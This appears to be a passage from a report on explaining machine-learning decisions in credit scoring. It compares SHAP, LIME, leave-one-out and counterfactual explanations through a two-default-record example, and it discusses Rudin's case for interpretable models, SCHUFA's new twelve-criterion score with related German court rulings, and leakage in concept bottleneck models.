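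Its main selling point had changed by then. Schwarz Digits' announcement, *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), presents the merger as a response to governments and companies that want control over their technology. In October, when Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, a new model for public administration and industry, the headline of dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) was "sovereign AI made in Germany".

Aleph Alpha was competing with much larger companies, and even buyers who care about explanations may prefer a better model without them to a weaker one with them. AtMan was also hard to keep as an advantage because the researchers published the method and its source code. The new offer could still help a buyer who wants auditable reasons. An organisation that runs a model on its own servers, with access to its weights, can let an expert suppress passages and rerun cases, which a customer of a closed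 online service usually can't do.

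## Explaining a finished model from outside

AtMan switches off part of a prompt and reruns the model to see what changes. Most post-hoc methods for credit scores and similar data work in much the same way. They feed altered versions of a case to the finished model and compare the outputs, so they don't need its weights. They differ in which alterations they try and how they summarise the results, so two methods can produce different but correct numbers for the same applicant.

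Suppose an applicant's credit file contains two default records, one from a phone company and one from an electricity supplier. Without them the applicant would score 500, and the lender approves scores of 450 or more. A strict model takes off 100 points if at least one record is present, while a lenient model takes off 100 points only if both are. Both models give this applicant 400, so the lender refuses the loan. To get it, the applicant would have to clear both records under the strict model but only one under the lenient model.

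### Leaving one item out

Leave-one-out removes a single feature, runs the model again and reports the difference:

effect of feature i = f(x) − f(x without i)

If the strict model runs without the phone record, the electricity record still triggers the deduction and the score stays at 400. Removing only the electricity record has the same result, so each record gets a value of 0, although together they lower the score by 100 points. Under the lenient model, removing either record restores the score to 500, so each record gets −100 and the two values add up to twice the real loss.

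All four numbers are correct. A value of 0 means that removing only this record would leave the score unchanged, and anyone who can run the model can check that with one extra run. An applicant will probably wrongly conclude that the record did no harm.

The method must also define "without". A file is still ordinary with one default record removed, but every applicant has an age and an income, so the method has to replace these with another value, such as zero or the average for other customers. The result depends on that choice. On the points sheet, three credit enquiries lower the score by 60 points compared with none, but by only 40 compared with one.

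### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built an explanation method called SHAP on this idea, with features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. SHAP starts from a base value, the output to expect when nothing is known about the applicant. It then adds the applicant's features one at a time and credits each with the change it brings. Because that change can depend on which features came earlier, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

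φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Starting from a file with neither record, the two records can be added in either order. Under the strict model, the first record added lowers the score from 500 to 400, and the second changes nothing. Each record therefore gets −100 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of −50. Under the lenient model, the first record changes nothing and the second lowers the score by 100, so the average is again −50. The applicant receives the same explanation from both models, although the two models call for opposite advice.

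Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The values and the base value add up to the output. A missing feature gets a value of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its value doesn't fall. The values of −50 and −50 meet these conditions under both models. But the conditions concern how to divide 100 points fairly between two records, which doesn't tell the applicant how to get the loan.

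In practice the base value usually comes from other customers. If 10 per cent of them have each record, independently of the other, each record gets −40.5 under the strict model and −49.5 under the lenient one. The numbers now differ because the average score is 481 under the strict model and 499 under the lenient one. The applicant still can't work out from these numbers how many records to clear.

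Filling in missing features with other customers' values causes another problem when features are related. If SHAP combines a young applicant's age with an older customer's 30 years of credit history, it runs the model on a person who could not exist. SHAP can instead estimate the missing features from the known ones, but then a postcode that the model never uses can receive a value because it helps to predict income. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that the two approaches agree only if the features are independent. If a lender reports SHAP values without naming the approach, readers cannot fully interpret them.

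A SHAP value of −50 means that this record lowered the score by 50 points on average, over all the orders in which the features could enter. There may be no change to the file that would move the score by 50 points, as in the two-record example. In their work on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues describe how doctors could misread SHAP values in a similar way. In one of their examples, a patient's predicted risk of heart disease falls as age increases, although the plot of SHAP values for age rises from younger to older patients and so suggests the opposite. The risk falls because changing the patient's age also changes the SHAP values of other features.

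### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for many variations of one case. It gives more weight to variations that resemble the original. The formula is usually a weighted sum of a few features, and its coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

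L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches the model f around the case x, πₓ contains the weights for closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complicated formulas.

With two records, only four versions of the file exist. If LIME weights all four equally, each record gets −50 under both models, as with SHAP. If each removed record halves a version's weight, the values become −33 under the strict model and −67 under the lenient one. As LIME gives more weight to the versions closest to the original file, the values approach the leave-one-out results of 0 and −100. The person running LIME sets this weighting, and Lundberg and Lee note that the usual choice is a rule of thumb. For the same applicant and the same strict model, each record could therefore get any value between 0 and −50.

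A LIME coefficient describes the substitute formula, which may fit the model badly. With equal weights, the formula misses the strict model's score by 25 points for every version of the file, and it gives the applicant's own file 375 instead of 400. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful simple formula if a model behaves very irregularly even close to the case, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. If a lender sends only the coefficients, the applicant can't tell how far to trust them.

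### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted explanations to help people act on a decision or contest it, and argued that this doesn't require explaining an algorithm's internal workings to a layperson.

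For the two default records, the counterfactual is "clear both" under the strict model and "clear either one" under the lenient model. The applicant can act on either statement. An auditor can confirm that a proposed change works by running the model once, but confirming that no smaller change would work may take a long search.

Someone also has to define "smaller" by deciding, for example, whether €5,000 more income is a bigger change than one fewer enquiry. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure open. They add that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful and recommend giving several different counterfactuals. With only one counterfactual from the lenient model, a lender could truthfully advise the applicant to clear the phone record and never mention the electricity record, which might be the one that is wrong and easy to remove.

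A counterfactual also holds constant other features that may change in real life. On the points sheet, an applicant who changes employer to earn €10,000 more gains 20 points for income but loses the 20 points for four years in the old job. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together so that the alternative is realistic.

### What grouping repairs

| | Strict model: either record costs 100 | Lenient model: only both together cost 100 |
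|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | −100 and −100 |
| SHAP, compared with a clean file | −50 and −50 | −50 and −50 |
| LIME, equal weights | −50 and −50 | −50 and −50 |
| Leaving out both records as a group | −100 for the pair | −100 for the pair |
| Counterfactual | Clear both | Clear either one |

Treating similar items as a group fixes leave-one-out for the strict model. The applicant learns that the pair lowered the score by 100 points and that clearing both would restore it to 500. Under the lenient model, grouping stops the loss from being counted twice, but it doesn't show that clearing one record is enough. An applicant who relied on this explanation might pay two disputed bills instead of one.

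The Bayreuth court told SCHUFA to group items only if removing any one of them makes no difference. Under the lenient model, SCHUFA would therefore list each record separately with the score of 500 the applicant would have without it, and the applicant could see that clearing either one would be enough. The rule would still mislead an applicant with three records if the model deducted 100 points for two or more. SCHUFA would group all three because removing just one would not change the score, although clearing two would be enough.

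A complete explanation would list the score for every combination of items. Two items have only four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so a readable explanation has to leave most of them out.

### Heat maps for images

Images have too many pixels to test combinations quickly, so many image methods use the network's internals instead. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed very slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one, so that the pixels' values sum to the difference between the two images' outputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network to the pixels, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it.

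The results usually appear as a heat map. Bright areas mark the pixels that the method scored as important, but they don't show whether the model responded to shape, colour or texture. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's gradients by the pixel's difference from a reference image, so if the reference is entirely black, a perfectly black crack in a glass vial gets a value of zero however much the model relies on it.

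### What an explanation rules out

People usually want an explanation to help them predict what the model would do in other cases, such as their own case a year later. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) examines when such predictions are justified. It treats an explanation as information that rules out some of the models a lender might be using.

At first, the applicant knows only that the model belongs to some class, such as all decision trees. The applicant's own score narrows this to the models that would give the same score, a set called F_predict. The explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the models that would give both the same score and the same explanation. Now draw a random sample S of other cases. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

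Pr( F_explain on S is smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

where "F_explain on S" means all the combinations of outputs that the remaining models could give to the people in the sample. In other words, there must be some chance that the explanation excludes a way of treating other people that the score alone had left open. A letter that merely repeats the score is perfectly faithful to the model but fails this test.

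SHAP values also fail this test if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The values for one applicant depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If features such as income are measured finely enough, randomly drawn people almost never share an exact value with the applicant. A deep tree can put each of these people in a separate tiny region, give them any output, and adjust its outputs elsewhere to keep the applicant's SHAP values the same. The applicant's SHAP values are therefore compatible with any treatment of any finite number of such people.

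SHAP values become informative if the applicant knows that the tree applies at most K yes/no tests to any case, because such a tree has at most 2ᴷ regions, which limits how much its decisions can vary. Gradients are likewise informative only if they can't change too abruptly from one case to the next. An ordinary counterfactual is uninformative for complex models because it reveals the decision at only one point. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest one is informative even for these models, since every closer case must get the same decision as the applicant, but practical search methods don't guarantee that. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

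These results concern what follows with certainty from an explanation when the model could be arbitrarily complex. Real models are finite, however. A credit model that adds up 500 decision trees, each eight questions deep, is equivalent to a single tree at most 4,000 questions deep, so its SHAP values are formally informative. But the proof then relies on a sample of about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ other cases, which is far too many to be of practical use to an applicant. Someone who assumes that banks rarely use bizarre models may also learn something from an explanation, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future research.

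Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. In the two-record example, where only four files are possible, SHAP values of −50 and −50 are informative because they rule out some models, such as one that ignores the phone record. But they don't show whether the applicant has to clear one record or both.

### What a loan applicant takes for granted

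The explanation-card paper applies this to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in the bank. The lender refuses a loan and states that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. The applicant plans to earn $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Günther and colleagues identify three assumptions that someone in this position tends to make without noticing:

- Going further in the same direction does no harm. A balance of $15,000 would also be enough, and so would $14,000 with a higher income.
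- The advice survives small changes in other features, such as being two years older.
- Similar applicants would get the same decision and the same advice.

None of this follows from the counterfactual, which concerns one exact combination of features. The second assumption fails for the small neural network from the beginning of this report. The original advice was correct for an applicant with four enquiries, who would get the loan with an income of €160,000. But if the new application adds a fifth enquiry to the file, the same income produces a score of 0 and the applicant is refused, because the loan now requires an income of €210,000.

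The lender can check these assumptions by running the model on neighbouring cases, and can pass on the results in explanation cards. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative once it comes with a region of other feature values in which it holds. The region also has to be large enough to be useful. For example, advice that holds only until the applicant's next birthday does little for someone who needs two years to save the money.

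### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The paper also compares six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several of the people. LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they explained large patches of images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Two gradient-based methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

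In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people with experience of machine learning and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

More recent work has found similar problems in credit scoring. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but their rankings of those eight were only weakly correlated (Kendall's tau of 0.43, not statistically significant). LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. They averaged SHAP over 100 applicants and LIME over 50, so differences between the samples may explain part of the disagreement.

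They also found that income raised the predicted risk for roughly half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. This may be reasonable, since the same income can be enough for a small loan and too low for a large one. But it means a lender can't tell every customer that a higher income counts in their favour.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested whether explanations depend on how the data are recorded. The model, a random forest, predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000. Patel left the model unchanged but grouped ages into three, five or ten bands and gave everyone in a band the same age. For 45 to 94 per cent of the 120 people tested, depending on the bands, the SHAP value for age changed by clearly more than its random variation while the predicted income class stayed the same. The ranking of the features barely changed. When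 Patel repeated the same calculation, LIME's values varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, and in four of six comparisons the bands affected LIME's values no more than this random variation did.

Some of the change in the SHAP values was legitimate. With three bands, the ages shifted by more than six years on average, so the model received different inputs, as Patel stresses. An auditor who wants to reproduce a SHAP value therefore needs the data in the exact form the model received.

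One possible response is to trust only what several methods agree on. In a case study on credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME with two ways of calculating SHAP values. The methods agree on the effects of having no checking account, having little in savings, and the loan's length and size, but not on the effect of age. The study treats the agreement as evidence of a real pattern in the model. It is some evidence, but several methods can miss the same thing. For example, SHAP and equally weighted LIME agree perfectly on the two default records, and neither distinguishes the strict model from the lenient one.

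### A true answer to a limited question

Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct, because they are answers to different questions. Each answer depends partly on how the method defines a feature's absence and what it compares the case with. Two attributions can even have opposite signs and both be correct. On the points sheet, for example, an income of €40,000 lowers the score compared with €50,000 and raises it compared with €30,000.

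A partial explanation can also reveal a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of the test data correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. LIME's simple formula didn't describe the whole classifier, but it showed that the classifier couldn't be trusted on other texts. Günther and colleagues likewise accept such methods for exploring data and finding bugs, where following up a false lead does little harm.

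A refused applicant usually can't investigate further. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who challenges a SHAP or LIME explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. This objection is part of the case for using readable models instead, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made most prominently. The objection is right about LIME, whose coefficients belong to a substitute formula, but it doesn't apply to all post-hoc explanations. Leave-one-out values and counterfactuals show what the model itself returns for particular inputs. Exact SHAP values are averages of such outputs, although software often only estimates them.

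The defence therefore works if the lender states the question along with the answer. "Each default record contributed −50 points" leaves out the question. Under the strict model, the lender could write, "Clearing both records would have raised your score to 500, but clearing only one would have left it at 400." That answers the applicant's question about the records, and an auditor can check it by running the model three times.

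An accurate explanation of the model may still leave out what the applicant most needs to know. In Pratama and Tseng's model, an earlier default ranked only sixteenth of 17 features because the lender's internal loan grade already reflected credit history. A letter based on the SHAP values would mention the grade but not the default, so the applicant would still need to know how the lender had arrived at the grade.

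## Models built so that their reasons can be read

Post-hoc methods gave conflicting numbers for the two default records because the effect of one record depended on the other. This cannot happen with a points sheet, because an enquiry subtracts 20 points whatever else is in the file. Leaving the enquiry out, averaging its effect over all orders as SHAP does, and reading the line on the sheet therefore give the same answer, as long as they compare the applicant with the same reference case. The lender can use the sum itself as the explanation.

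### Points, trees and curves

Many points scores start out as a logistic regression, a statistical formula that estimates the probability p that a borrower will repay:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of repayment, and each weight b is fitted to past cases. To make a points sheet, a statistician multiplies all the weights by the same number and rounds them. For 20 points to double the odds, that number must be 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9, so a feature with a weight of −0.69 subtracts 20 points. On this scale, telling an applicant that three enquiries took 60 points off their score also means that the enquiries cut the estimated odds of repayment to an eighth, which an auditor can test against repayment data.

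The reason for a decision tree's output is the path that led to it. Suppose a lender's tree tests whether an applicant has more than two recent enquiries and, if so, whether the applicant earns more than €50,000. The lender refuses an applicant with three enquiries and an income of €40,000, and its letter can repeat the path: "With more than two enquiries, we require an income above €50,000." In a tree, one feature's effect can depend on another, which isn't possible in a points sheet. But a tree is readable only if it is short, because each added level of tests can double the number of outcomes.

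Additive models replace each fixed weight with a curve:

f(x) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The curve for years in the job might rise steeply at first and then level off. To explain a score, the lender reads one value from each curve and adds the values. Some versions also include small tables for pairs of features.

Rich Caruana and colleagues published the best-known example in 2015. Their additive model, trained on hospital records, linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. Since asthma had its own term in the sum, doctors could see the problem and change that term without touching the rest.

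### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published the article "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable ...". She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, it would be the same function, and a lender could use it instead of the model. If it agrees with the model on 90 per cent of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and an applicant has no way of knowing whether they are in that group.

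Rudin's claim is right about explanations that imitate the model, as LIME's formula does, but not about counterfactuals. A counterfactual leaves out most of what the model does but can correctly report one of its outputs. The claim should therefore be weaker: a short explanation of a complicated model is either wrong somewhere or incomplete. An incomplete explanation can still mislead, as the advice to earn €160,000 did.

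Rudin also claims that readable models predict about as well as opaque ones when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, as credit files do. In one of her examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The example also shows that a readable model can use grounds many people would reject. A German credit score is not allowed to use age or sex. Rudin's theoretical argument is that many different models usually fit the same data almost equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

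She concludes from these claims that high-stakes decisions should use readable models. She proposes banning opaque models for certain decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Researchers often compare such models by their AUC. For loans, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who repaid a better score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The pneumonia figures below are from Caruana and colleagues, and the others are from a 2019 paper by the Microsoft team that develops software for such additive models.

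| Task | Plain logistic regression | Additive model with curves and pairs | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.846 (random forest) |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.927 (boosted trees) |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 (boosted trees) |

Developers have an interest in good results for their own method, but a broader comparison supports their findings. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, with 68,500 training runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

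The simplest readable models can still predict noticeably worse. In 2021, Alonso and Carbó of the Bank of Spain compared boosted trees with a sparse logistic regression on a Spanish bank's loans. They estimated that the boosted trees' better predictions could reduce the capital the bank must hold by 12.4 to 17 per cent. The income figures in the table suggest that curves can close much of such a gap, but a sheet of curves and pair tables is harder to explain to an applicant than a list of points.

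Opaque models have also improved since 2019. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, beat boosted trees on 29 classification datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Its average score was 0.939, against 0.752 for the best rival with default settings, on a scale that sets the worst method on each dataset to 0 and the best to 1. This scale magnifies differences that may be tiny in practice. Even so, the claim that interpretable models perform about as well as opaque ones has to be tested again whenever a stronger opaque model appears.

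Rudin's second claim is therefore a sound starting assumption for credit data, but not a good universal rule. Her milder proposal fits this evidence best because it would require providers to measure the difference in their own case. The result would fit well in the technical documentation required by the AI Act, which must describe trade-offs.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new credit score that works like the points sheet. SCHUFA calls it "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks". It has twelve criteria, each worth a published number of points, and the points add up to between 100 and 999. The old scores drew on about 250 data points, according to *The new SCHUFA score*, a guide from BBVA, a bank that already uses the new score.

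The consumer guide *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists the range for every criterion, and SCHUFA's own pages give the steps in between for most. Suppose an applicant moved for a job eight months ago and has always paid every bill. They have had a current account with an overdraft for four years and have never had a credit card or a loan. In the past year they opened one more account and had their credit checked by two online shops.

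| Criterion | Possible points | This applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Four years | 23 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | No card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Eight months | 6 |
| Age of newest revolving credit | 0–36 | None | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past year | 0–117 | One | 82 |
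| Enquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| New instalment loans, past year | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining loan term | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Credit status | 0–19 | No loan | 9 |
| Mortgage or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **680** |

The applicant is 319 points short of the maximum and can see how many points each criterion accounts for. The recent move accounts for 88, more than any other criterion. The table also shows that getting a first credit card would lower the score at once, because SCHUFA gives 24 points for having no card and none for a card less than six months old. If the bank's enquiry came more than 28 days after the earlier one, it would count separately and reduce the 82 points to 44. Together, these changes would lower the score from 680 to 618. Even after a year,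 the card would earn only 23 points, one fewer than having no card.

Such a statement meets most of the conditions for an auditable reason. It is specific and easy to follow, and anyone with the table and the applicant's data can repeat the sum. An applicant who finds a mistake can prove it without access to SCHUFA's computers, which the claimant in Bayreuth could not have done with the list of scores that the court ordered. The steps in the table can make a score change suddenly. According to SCHUFA, a person who has lived somewhere for a year and 30 days still belongs to the "7 months or more" category and moves up the next day. But the rule is public, so the person can see why the score changed.

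While a default remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the company only that a payment problem exists, which is also a readable reason, though a severe one. Once the debt is paid, the criterion gives 100 points, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA deletes the entry after three years.

The sum can't show whether the weights are good. SCHUFA held both the old data and the new points, so it could have published how well each score separates people who pay from people who don't. SCHUFA says on its methods page that external experts have confirmed the "scientific nature and selectivity" of its procedures, but it gives no figures there. Huertas's client briefing for PwC, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, repeats SCHUFA's statement that tests by business customers confirmed a high predictive accuracy. Without a number for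 each score, the largest switch to a readable model in German credit can't be used to test Rudin's second claim. Since November, Section 37a has entitled applicants to learn how informative a score is, so such figures may now become public.

The new score changed how SCHUFA rates many individuals. According to SCHUFA figures reported by Huertas, 83 per cent of consumers stayed in the same class, 9 per cent moved up and 8 per cent moved down, mostly from "excellent" to "good". If these shares apply to all of the roughly 68 million people on whom SCHUFA stores data, more than five million dropped a class. Two scores can be equally accurate overall and still rate many people differently.

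### The scores still running beside it

An applicant who adds up the twelve criteria may get a score that the lender never used, because the lender may still use one of SCHUFA's old industry scores. When SCHUFA gave an update, about a quarter of the companies that bought the old scores had switched to the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to have switched by the end of 2026. The six old scores, which cover banks, telecommunications and retail among other industries, may remain in use until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before switching.

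The old scores are much harder to read. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a man who received a table of the scores that SCHUFA had sent out about him within a year. For enquiries from the same bank, the stated probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter did not explain the difference.

His case led to a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on 21 October 2026. The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted its criteria. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice overturned this order and held that a person can demand a deeper explanation only if the score had noticeable consequences for a contract. But the court also made such consequences easier to prove, because courts will presume that the score caused a refusal if the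 refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score. On this point, its position was closer to the Bayreuth court's than to the Nuremberg court's. Hubrig objects that people now get transparency only after the damage is done. That is true of the old scores, but anyone can look up the new one in a free account before applying for anything.

Other scores will remain after 2028. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which found that SCHUFA has offered banks a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025. Banks request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also obtain data from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score and that its new score replaces only the six industry scores.

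This matters more than one would expect from the small number of mortgage enquiries. If a bank combines the published score with extra data in its own model, the applicant can recalculate the 680 points and still not know why the bank refused. To find out, the applicant would have to ask the bank, which since November must explain its credit check.

### Complaints from March to May

The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints about the new score from advice centres between March and May 2026. In its *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), people describe ratings that fell although their finances hadn't changed, and enquiries that SCHUFA answered only in general terms or not at all. One man reported that SCHUFA would correct the age of his address only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. Others lost points for switching to a cheaper bank account.

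The federation states in a footnote that its cases are particularly striking and allow no conclusion about how often such problems occur. It also campaigns for consumers and reports the cases as the consumers involved described them. The cases are useful for showing that these problems exist and what they look like, but they can't show that the new score is worse than the old ones.

The day after SCHUFA published all twelve factors in its new score, a man in Saxony complained that he couldn't see "which specific factors" had led to the change in his rating. The table explains only the new score. To see why it was lower than the old one, he would have needed a readable version of both. People may therefore find a transparent score confusing when it replaces an opaque one, even if the new calculation is clear.

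A 22-year-old complained that the score treated ordinary facts of a young person's life as risks. SCHUFA says that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are rated "good" or "excellent", as Jäger reports, and a consumer advice centre considered the charge of unfairness only partly justified, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*. The points table partly supports the complaint. Age isn't a criterion, but up to 244 points depend on how long someone has had their oldest bank contract, oldest credit card and current address. Since minors can't normally take on credit, hardly anyone under 38 can earn all 69 points for a bank contract of at least 20 years. A reader can work out this link with age by hand from the table, whereas an outsider would need access and many test runs to discover it in an opaque model.

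### €300,000 in the bank and a score of 695

Another man told an advice centre in Lower Saxony that he had more than €300,000 in liquid funds and no debts. His score was 695, and he felt "impaired and damaged" by it. The federation's report doesn't specify the criteria on which he lost points.

No criterion counts savings, so his money could not have raised his score, and having no debts may even have lowered it. A person with no credit card, no mortgage and no history of instalment loans can reach at most 877 points. If that describes him, he lost at least 182 more points on other criteria, for example because of a recent move or several enquiries. He could look up each deduction and check the addition, and he would probably find no error.

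He would then have an auditable reason for his 695 points but could still reasonably object to its justification. SCHUFA justifies its criteria statistically, for example by stating that people with mortgages default less often. This can be true of people with 695 points as a group and still be a bad reason to doubt someone who could pay the bill many times over from savings. An online shop that sees only the score can't correct for this, but a bank that sees his account can, and Jäger notes that banks also check income and spending.

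Readability at least lets him make this objection precisely. He can point out that the score leaves out the fact that matters most in his case, and nobody can answer that this fact may have affected the score in some hidden way.

### Whether the ban on address data changed the score

There is little sign that Section 37a's ban on address data, in force since 20 November 2026, forced SCHUFA to drop its criterion for time at the current address. The criterion was still on SCHUFA's website in July, and the headline of Hartmann (2026), in *Schufa*, still referred to twelve criteria on 21 October. Both sources date from before the ban took effect, so they don't show whether SCHUFA dropped the criterion afterwards.

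It is also legally unclear whether the ban on using addresses covers the number of years someone has lived in a flat. The legislature banned addresses because it feared discrimination by neighbourhood. That purpose favours SCHUFA, which can argue that the number reveals nothing about the neighbourhood. A strict reading of "addresses" favours the applicant, who can reply that SCHUFA calculates the number from stored addresses and that the ban makes no exception for this.

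Germany's data protection authorities stated their view of the section six days after it took effect, without mentioning this criterion. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), the section applies directly only to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. For other scores, companies should still consider the reasons for the list of banned data when they weigh their interests against those of the people they score. SCHUFA would therefore have to defend the criterion in both cases, but the ban strictly binds it only where lenders rely on the score so heavily that it counts as the decision. The Federal Court's new presumption will make it easier for applicants to show such reliance.

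If SCHUFA had to remove the criterion, anyone could work out the effect. The applicant with 680 points would lose 6, and someone with 20 years at the same address would lose 94, unless SCHUFA redistributed the points.

### Networks with concepts in the middle

A points sheet needs features that already mean something. An X-ray consists of pixels, and no table could usefully assign points to each one. Leonelli raises a similar objection to Rudin's argument in the case of text: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Researchers have therefore tried to make part of a neural network readable.

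A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first scores an image for concepts that people have named in advance, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space in a knee. The second calculates the result from those scores alone, often with a weighted sum. A doctor can see which concepts raised the result, look for them in the image, correct any wrong scores and have the second part recalculate.

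Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this design in 2020. On knee X-rays, it graded arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 grades against 0.44. It did worse on photographs of 200 bird species, for which it used 112 concepts such as wing colour. It misclassified 24 per cent of them when the team trained its two parts separately and 20 per cent when they trained them together, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network. The accuracy lost by using readable concepts seems to depend on whether those concepts contain the information the task requires.

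Training both parts together improves accuracy but makes the explanation less trustworthy. Suppose the first part gives "narrowed joint space" a score of 0.81 for X-rays from one hospital and 0.84 for those from another. A doctor reads both as "probably yes". If the second hospital treats more severe cases, the second part can learn to treat 0.84 as a sign of severe arthritis. The symptom's score then also contains information about the hospital, which researchers call leakage, and the stated reason is false even though the symptom is present in the image.

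Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their model used only two concepts, whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. It still did much better than chance at predicting whether other digits were odd or even, although neither concept applied to them. In 2025 Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues proposed two measures of leakage, one for surplus information about the task and one for information that concepts carry about each other. These measures predicted how a model would behave when someone corrected its concepts. They also found substantial leakage in concept embedding models, a popular variant that represents each concept as a list of numbers, under every setting they tried.

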